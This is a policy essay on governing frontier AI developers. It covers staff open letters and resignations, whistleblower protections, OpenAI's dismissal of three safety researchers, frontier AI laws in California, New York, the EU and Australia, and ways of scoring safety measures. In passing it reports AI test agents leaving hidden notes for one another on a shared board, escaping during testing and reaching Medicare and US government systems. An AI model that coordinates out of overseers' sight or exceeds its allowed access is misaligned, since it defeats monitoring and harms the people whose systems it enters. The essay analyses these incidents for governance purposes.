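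The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help protect national security. By then Google had also become more willing to confront its staff, dismissing about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

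For several years the protest changed what Google built, which is more than many written policies achieve. But managers could still withdraw the concession, because the employees had not obtained a contract, a board seat or any other means of enforcing it once the company's interests changed.

Employees at rival companies have since tried to act together. In 2026 hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They believed officials were playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying this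 tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

A public list of names addresses the same lack of information among staff. Suppose each of 100 researchers would refuse a task if at least 20 colleagues did too. If they don't know this about each other, nobody refuses, and managers see no opposition. A list of 30 names could lead the other 70 to join them.

But managers can dispute a letter and carry on. In late 2025, Amazon employees warned that the company's "warp-speed approach to AI development" would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false" (Fortune, 2025).

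### *Pacing the Frontier*

A copy of the signatory list from 28 July 2026, the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, contains 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. In a later post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers.

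The signatories included researchers and also managers such as OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Dario Amodei. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They addressed the request to the US government and did not threaten to withhold their work.

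Seventy of them added public comments, and their views differ widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every future he can foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now.

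They also disagree about who might gain. Dylan Moore of OpenAI insists that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objects that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace development could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a carefully planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis.

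The list is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they would agree on when to use it. Leaving out the divisive questions helped to attract signatures but left the signatories with no shared demand to enforce. They also faced little resistance from their employers. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Nobody yet knows how many signatories would refuse to work on a training run that their own company wanted.

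### Resignations in protest

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, went further and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing after Coxon left.

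His resignation reached people whom the July statement had not, including lawmakers. Its effect on the companies is harder to judge, because Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier and the attack had also alarmed many people. A resignation draws attention partly because the person gives up something by resigning, which is also why few people will do it and each of them can do it only once.

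### Reporting danger

Volkswagen's engineers told their managers that they objected to the cheating software but, as McNamara and colleagues note, did not take their concerns to the authorities. Someone at an AI company with similar concerns may have no authority to report them to, because building a dangerous model is often legal.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that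 under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter that the signatories had reason to fear. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, but executives then lose interest and cut the team's funding. When the team's members speak out, the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility.

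California has since filled part of the legal gap. Under its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no other law. They can report it to the authorities, a manager with authority over them or a colleague who works on such risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

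The main gap is that this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who happened to find the agents' message board in May might not qualify, and a contractor would not. The law also does not protect people for telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. That protection extends to contractors and sometimes to those who go public, but only when they report a breach of the law.

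Companies can offer whistleblowers more protection than the law requires, but staff need to know the terms. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

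A safe channel is still useless if the recipient does nothing. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about warnings it had received before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to their letter, two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers were relying on the New York Times for this. If the account is right, the employees spoke up as this view hopes staff will, but the executives they told had a commercial reason not to listen.

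### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been campaigning for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Wang had helped popularise the idea of pacing.

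The two sides agree on part of the story. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher hired to help with METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

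The rest is disputed. The table draws on Hindustan Times, The Indian Express (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once; raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it | The stated reasons were a pretext, and their safety work was the real one |
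| Did they pass on company secrets? | They mishandled information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
| Did the Signal messages matter? | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Why Wang? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email in itself | It told her that this access was the reason; she had asked to lose it, opened one message by mistake and reported it |
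| Did they get an explanation? | It keeps individual employment matters private | They received nothing in writing |

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It may have a good reason but be unable to share it because of privacy or security. The researchers cannot easily clear themselves either, because messages that would show what they told Greenblatt may no longer exist. The case resembles that of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

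The dismissals can discourage others even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid it. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. Anthropic, by comparison, has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model designs.

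California's law might only partly help the three. It does not cover talking to METR or Greenblatt. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, which could count as a protected report if he reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic danger. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI had an independent reason to dismiss him.

### Can staff afford to refuse?

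Shares give employees a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, just as they gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back in 2023. But a researcher with millions in the bank can also afford to resign. Much depends on whether staff can already sell their shares, because shares that they receive only if they stay, or that the company can take back, tie them to the employer. That is why the exit agreements OpenAI abandoned in 2024 were so important. The 533 people at Anthropic who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did so months before their company's stock market listing, but signing did not require them to give anything up.

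A company can also replace people who refuse. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most cared more about pay, location and workplace culture than about ethics. Many of those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them said that they needed the money or that no employer was any better. The sample is small and unrepresentative, although all the respondents had attended institutions that taught some AI ethics.

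Few new graduates could take over a frontier training run, so senior specialists have more bargaining power than the survey suggests, but that power may not last. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that a year earlier he had written his own code, and that Claude, the company's model, now writes it and runs experiments on his instructions. If models come to do most of the research, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a company could lose many of its scientists and carry on. Staff who want lasting protections, such as a right to refuse or a seat on a committee, would do better to bargain for them while the company still needs their work.

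When cautious people leave, the share of remaining staff who would object to a reckless run also falls. If four people in a team of ten would object and three of them leave, the share drops from 40% to 14%. OpenAI lost several safety leaders in 2024. In May, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, wrote that safety had fallen behind "shiny products", according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv. Schulman left for Anthropic in August but said that a lack of support for safety research was not the reason. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 two successive heads of the company's team on catastrophic risks had moved to other work.

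OpenAI still had worried staff after these departures. Two years later, 330 of its employees, including its head of safety, signed *Pacing the Frontier* on or before its first day. People who leave can also strengthen a more careful rival or join an outside evaluator. But they can no longer see the next training run or try to stop it from inside. Leaving makes most sense for someone whose warnings managers already ignore and who can explain the danger publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who can still get a test changed or a run delayed may prevent more harm by staying.

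## The case that only law can make restraint hold

A researcher who persuades one company to cancel a dangerous training run has no say over a rival that plans the same run. A law can bind both companies, even if one never promised to be careful. Amodei had come round to this view by the end of November 2026.

The full argument has four premises. The first is that restraint costs money, and the second is that voluntary schemes cannot punish companies that stay out or cheat. The third, which follows from these, is that the least careful company puts pressure on the others to match it. The fourth is that when companies visibly regulate themselves, voters and politicians lose interest in passing a law. This last premise is the strongest claim, because it implies that a weak voluntary measure can be worse than none.

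### Costs, sanctions and the pace of the race

Some of the best evidence of how much restraint can hurt a company comes from inside Anthropic. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety policy, recalling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both men were defending a looser policy, so they had a reason to stress the competition.

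Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the loosening in July 2024. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. They were right about Anthropic's promise to pause, but their reasoning goes too far. Investors later bought heavily into Anthropic despite its warning that it might put its public purpose ahead of profit. Those investors have yet to see it give up a year of profits, which would test them much more than a delay of a few weeks.

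The premise about sanctions is true of AI companies' current schemes. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models once they are in use, finds that enforcement under self-regulation relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Three of the verification methods it rates cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outsider to certify the results. But the paper defines self-regulation as having no such outsider, and acknowledges that an industry could create one. Companies could also sign contracts with penalties. The American nuclear industry's own body has real influence over its members, though a government regulator backs it.

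Existing law can also punish some broken promises. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, notes in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission has already acted against the companies DoNotPay and Air AI for claims about AI that they could not support. The Commission cannot bring this kind of case against a company that made no promises.

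Whether the least careful company then sets the pace depends on how close it is to the leaders. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company with a large enough lead can ignore a reckless follower. Among close rivals, the least careful company plausibly does set the pace, and Anthropic used this argument to justify its own change of policy in February 2026. Gallagher concludes that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". Events since July do not fully fit that pattern. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic paused some releases while rivals remained free to continue. Public alarm can evidently push companies toward more caution for a while.

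A national law has a similar gap, because it can bind every company that does business in the country but can't stop a developer elsewhere from racing ahead. The claim that only law can make restraint hold therefore has to mean law in several countries at once, or in the few where developers train their models.

### Does self-regulation weaken the demand for law?

The main evidence that private regulation preempts public regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for strict rules. Audubon, the American bird conservation society, helped them reach the activists.

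Participants first rated their support for a strict government measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about ways companies might regulate themselves, and rated the strict measure again. The companies' promises could be deep (70% recycled content in the packaging) or shallow (30%), and broad (every company in the industry taking part) or narrow (half of them).

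Even modest voluntary schemes reduced support for the government measure in all three groups. Malhotra (2019) gives the results of simulations based on the experiments, which estimated how often the side that wanted regulation would prevail:

| What companies do | How often the pro-regulation side prevails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Every company makes a shallow promise | 16% |
| Every company makes a deep promise | 4% |

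People responded much more to how many companies took part than to what they promised to do. A shallow promise from the whole industry had an effect of 52 percentage points, about four-fifths of the 64 points for a deep one. A deep promise from only half the companies made little difference.

If the same holds for AI, a vague pledge signed by every leading developer would weaken the demand for law more than one company's strict policy would. The White House Accord, which has six signatories and no sanctions in its text, is fairly close to such a pledge. But participants in the experiments rated the same measure twice in quick succession, on a subject where nobody expected a sudden catastrophe. The experiments also could not show how people would react if the promise failed in public, as OpenAI's safeguards did in July.

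By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports another pair of experiments in which voluntary action by companies sometimes increased support for a law. When companies announced a practice such as selling eggs from cage-free hens, people sometimes became more willing to make it compulsory, perhaps because the announcement drew attention to a problem. The effect depended on people's politics.

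Surveys about AI itself are also mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found in most of its statistical models that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in AI companies and support for regulation. On average, its respondents preferred government to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Neither survey shows how a new pledge affects opinion, since people who trust companies may differ from others in many ways.

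Pre-emption can have benefits too. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators, shows that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Those savings may justify a few years' delay for recycled packaging, but the delay is harder to justify when the harm could be large and permanent.

### Laws built on company frameworks

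The recent history of AI law contradicts the simplest version of the pre-emption argument. Companies published safety frameworks, and legislators then wrote laws that require them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to maintain such frameworks. California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The European Union's code of practice calls for similar documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and steps to reduce risk.

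Company practice may still have limited what the laws contain. CSIS observes that the most demanding bills failed, while those that resembled industry practice passed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills includes that duty. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from the final versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

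The frameworks may have given legislators a modest option that they adopted in place of a stronger one. But companies fought SB 1047 so hard that perhaps no law would have passed without the frameworks. Illinois has approved a bill, S.B. 315, that makes outside audits compulsory, which is some evidence that the frameworks don't put a fixed limit on what laws can require.

### What becomes enforceable

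SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The company decides what to do about each of these topics.

California's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework, leaves out a required topic or breaks its own published rules. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But addressing a required topic weakly is not in itself a breach.

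Suppose one company writes that it will never use a new model internally until outsiders have tested it, while another writes that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the test and their models cause the same harm, the attorney general can pursue the first company for breaking its rule but would struggle to pursue the second, even though it was no more careful. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

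Legal force therefore makes precise promises harder to break, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Gallagher argues that this has already happened at Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She says this document sets out levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments stay in the voluntary policy. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably pass the company. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its fuller voluntary one.

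The European rules go further, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and is still subject to the Act. A European regulator can in principle find that a company followed its own framework fully and still did too little.

| Rules | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
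|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Optional; the company must disclose whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Optional, with disclosure | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Signatories must arrange it, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
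| Australia (proposed) | Compulsory | "Rapidly"; no number yet | "Significant"; no number yet |

Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion early in 2026. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than half an hour of sales, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million. A small fine can still matter if the lawsuit exposes internal documents or frightens customers, but by itself it does not outweigh the profit from an early release.

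### Washington and Canberra

In 2026 the American government preferred voluntary cooperation to legal requirements. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was skilled at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, then described a process in which companies would release models only once they had "been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. Yet on 12 June the government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model. The government had strong legal powers and could use them quickly, but it used them to restrict who could use a model rather than how a company trained one.

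The summer's incidents did not change this approach much. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that autonomous agents had also got into sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House reportedly still wanted the companies behind the planned Standards Authority to agree among themselves first. In a speech at the United Nations, President Trump attacked calls to slow AI down.

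Australia's government responded to a smaller incident with a plan for compulsory rules. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but took no sensitive personal data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. OpenAI sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

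On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would face mandatory duties and a new regulator able to penalise them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. The first duty would cover training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

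The government has published no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier company. It had already planned some AI legislation before it knew of the breach. Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot* reported in July that ministers expected to bring a bill on AI standards to parliament early in 2027. The breach probably made the safety rules stricter and more urgent.

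A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, and at least 44 of those days passed before the company knew about it. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI discovered the breach could have cut the delay by one to five weeks. Only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have reduced the rest.

Enforcement would also be difficult for Australia because developers do most of their training abroad. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's proposals for dealing with this, which are not yet law. The committee recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. It would also stop regulators from using some compulsory incident reports to impose penalties,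 so that companies have less reason to hide what they find.

### The reply from people who favour internal measures

Defenders of internal measures answer that a law does nothing until competent people carry it out. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the November plan, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. His society represents technology workers and would gain from a requirement for qualified staff, but the Hugging Face attack supports his point. OpenAI's responders had the alert on 27 June and misjudged it, and a legal duty to respond would not have helped them understand the agents' messages.

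They also argue that legislators cannot foresee every hazard. A year earlier, few would have thought to write a rule about test agents leaving notes for one another on a shared server. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of her view, sees SB 53's lack of prescribed methods as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

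This is a good objection to detailed technical rules but a weaker one to law in general. The Australian government's review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need a list of every hazard. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. An AI version would give managers a legal reason to pay for the monitoring, audits and trained staff that supporters of internal measures want. But "reasonable steps" has no settled meaning for frontier AI, so companies and courts would have to guess for some years.

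### Common ground and open disagreements

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and hardly anyone thinks a company should write its own rules and be the only judge of whether it kept them. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards. She prefers the American accounting model, in which an expert non-profit writes the rules under a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for licensed private bodies that would compete to meet goals the government sets. BBB National Programs, which favors self-regulation, wants standards and independent evaluation, and does not think voluntary review by government amounts to accountability.

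They still disagree about whether the threat of punishment changes what a worried company would have done anyway. SB 53 is one test. If the frameworks it requires from developers become more specific over the next few years, legal force is probably strengthening developers' promises. If the frameworks become vaguer while the detail moves into voluntary documents, Gallagher's criticism will look right, and legislators will need to specify the minimum content themselves.

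Illinois may offer a clearer test, because its bill makes outside audits compulsory while California leaves them optional. If a developer that had always refused an outside audit commissioned one when the Illinois requirement took effect, that would be good evidence that the law made the difference. But the White House Accord already calls for its signatories to hire auditors, so the most informative cases will be developers that never signed it.

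## How to tell whether a measure lowers risk

If a developer commissions an outside audit because Illinois requires one, the law has changed what the company does. Whether anyone is safer depends on what the auditors find and what managers do about it. People arguing over company rules, industry pledges and laws often treat changing a company's behavior and making people safer as a single claim, although each needs different evidence.

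A rule might bar staff from testing a model with strong hacking skills unless a live monitor is running. Its supporters could be making any of four claims.

| Claim about the monitoring rule | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The company adopted it | The text, its date, and the models and activities it covers |
| Staff carried it out | Logs showing that the monitor ran in every test the rule covers, checked by someone outside the team |
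| It changed a decision | A record of what managers planned before an alert and did after it, and a reason to think they would not have changed course anyway |
| It reduced harm | A comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule |

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, OpenAI's monitoring worked in June when it raised an alert about the agents' message board, but the test continued.

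Harm can also decrease without a rule. If a cautious engineer turns on the monitor out of habit, the test is safer, but a researcher who studies only written policies will miss the improvement.

### Why a fall in harm is hard to prove

Catastrophes are rare, so a decade without one is weak evidence that a measure works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and that a measure would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if the measure does nothing, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, if it works. Someone who began 50% confident that the measure works would end the decade only 53% confident. To reach odds of 20 to 1, they would need almost 300 years without a catastrophe.

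Companies also choose their own measures, and the ones that choose strict measures may have been careful already. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The Forum may improve its members, but they are also among the largest and best-known developers, with more staff to write policies and more reporters asking about them. The companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the promises better.

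A drug trial gets around this problem by giving the drug to half the patients, chosen at random. Researchers ran a similar trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where hundreds of factories could take part. This would be hard to do with frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful and most already have a safety framework. It is easier to compare the same companies before and after a change, as studies of other industries often do, but several things usually change at once. In the months after July 2026, OpenAI rewrote its monitoring rules, journalists and legislators began to watch the company closely, and its rivals were reporting incidents of their own. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, nobody will be able to tell how much each of these contributed.

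Risky work can also move to another company. A developer that cancels a dangerous training run reduces the danger from its own models. But if its researchers then leave for a rival that does the same work with weaker safeguards, the total danger may not fall, and could rise. Someone who studied only the first developer would still count the cancellation as a success.

Technical safeguards are easier to study, because a developer can run the same test with and without them. OpenAI did roughly this after the Hugging Face attack, when it repeated that kind of test with its public chatbot's settings. The comparison suggests that the safeguards work when they are on. The failure in July was that staff had not turned them on, and the comparison can't show whether they will next time.

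### An invented calculation

A simple calculation can show how much depends on each step between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a company's rule covers a given hazard with probability 0.8, its tests detect the hazard with probability 0.6, its leaders act on the finding with probability 0.5, and what they do works with probability 0.9. The measure prevents harm only if all four things happen:

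0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.216

The measure therefore prevents 21.6% of cases, even though every step works at least half the time. How much improving a single step helps depends heavily on which step it is.

| Change | Cases prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Leaders' action always works (0.9 to 1) | 24.0% |
| The rule covers every hazard (0.8 to 1) | 27.0% |
| Tests detect more hazards (0.6 to 0.9) | 32.4% |
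| Leaders act more often (0.5 to 0.9) | 38.9% |

Better drafting can raise only the coverage figure, so even a perfectly written rule would prevent no more than 27% of cases in this example. Leaders' willingness to act is the weakest step, so increasing it helps more than any other change in the table.

These percentages apply to one company. If it accounts for a quarter of the industry's risk and no other developer adopts the measure, the industry avoids a quarter of 21.6%, or 5.4% of cases. If a third of the prevented cases then reappear at a rival, the figure drops to 3.6%. If every developer adopted the measure and applied it equally well, the figure would be 21.6%. The difference is an argument for joint agreements and for law, but an agreement that spreads a weak measure to everyone still leaves 78.4% of cases.

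The calculation assumes that each hazard has only one chance of being caught, although a later test may find what an earlier one missed, and that no other safeguard would have stopped the harm. Each probability must also apply to the cases that got through the earlier steps. For example, the 0.5 is the chance that leaders act on a hazard the tests have found, so surveying managers about hazards in general would give the wrong number.

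It also counts every case equally, which matters a lot if some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose half the hazards are obvious and half are subtle. Tests find 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Leaders act on 60% of the obvious findings but only 20% of the subtle ones, because the evidence for those is easier to dispute. The averages and the overall result of 21.6% are the same as before, but the company now prevents 38.9% of the obvious cases and 4.3% of the subtle ones. If subtle hazards cause 90% of the total harm, the measure prevents less than 8% of it.

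### Three attempts to score companies

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real developer. Researchers have instead scored companies against lists of good practice, mostly using documents the companies publish.

Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

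Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them made no such models and passed automatically, but the other half averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

All 16 companies had already signed the commitments, so the study tests whether they published evidence of carrying them out. A company with excellent security that keeps the details secret scores zero, the same as a company with no security. The scoring can also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although, as the study points out, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six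 months after making a promise, partly to show whether the promise changed what they did.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, measured adoption in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100%. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

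The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for appointing an executive responsible for risk was also zero. The criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of accidents, so the low scores are partly due to the field being young. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that many of the gaps are avoidable. SaferAI had itself helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

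The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written policy. Its July edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

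The index mixes several of the four claims. Its area on safety frameworks mainly assesses what companies have adopted, and uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. The risk assessment area covers tests that companies have carried out. The area on current harms includes safety benchmarks and known incidents, which are closer to outcomes, but a company with few incidents may have good safeguards, few users or good luck. The overall grade averages the six areas, which makes it hard to interpret. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it weakened its promise to pause, although one reviewer thought this change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

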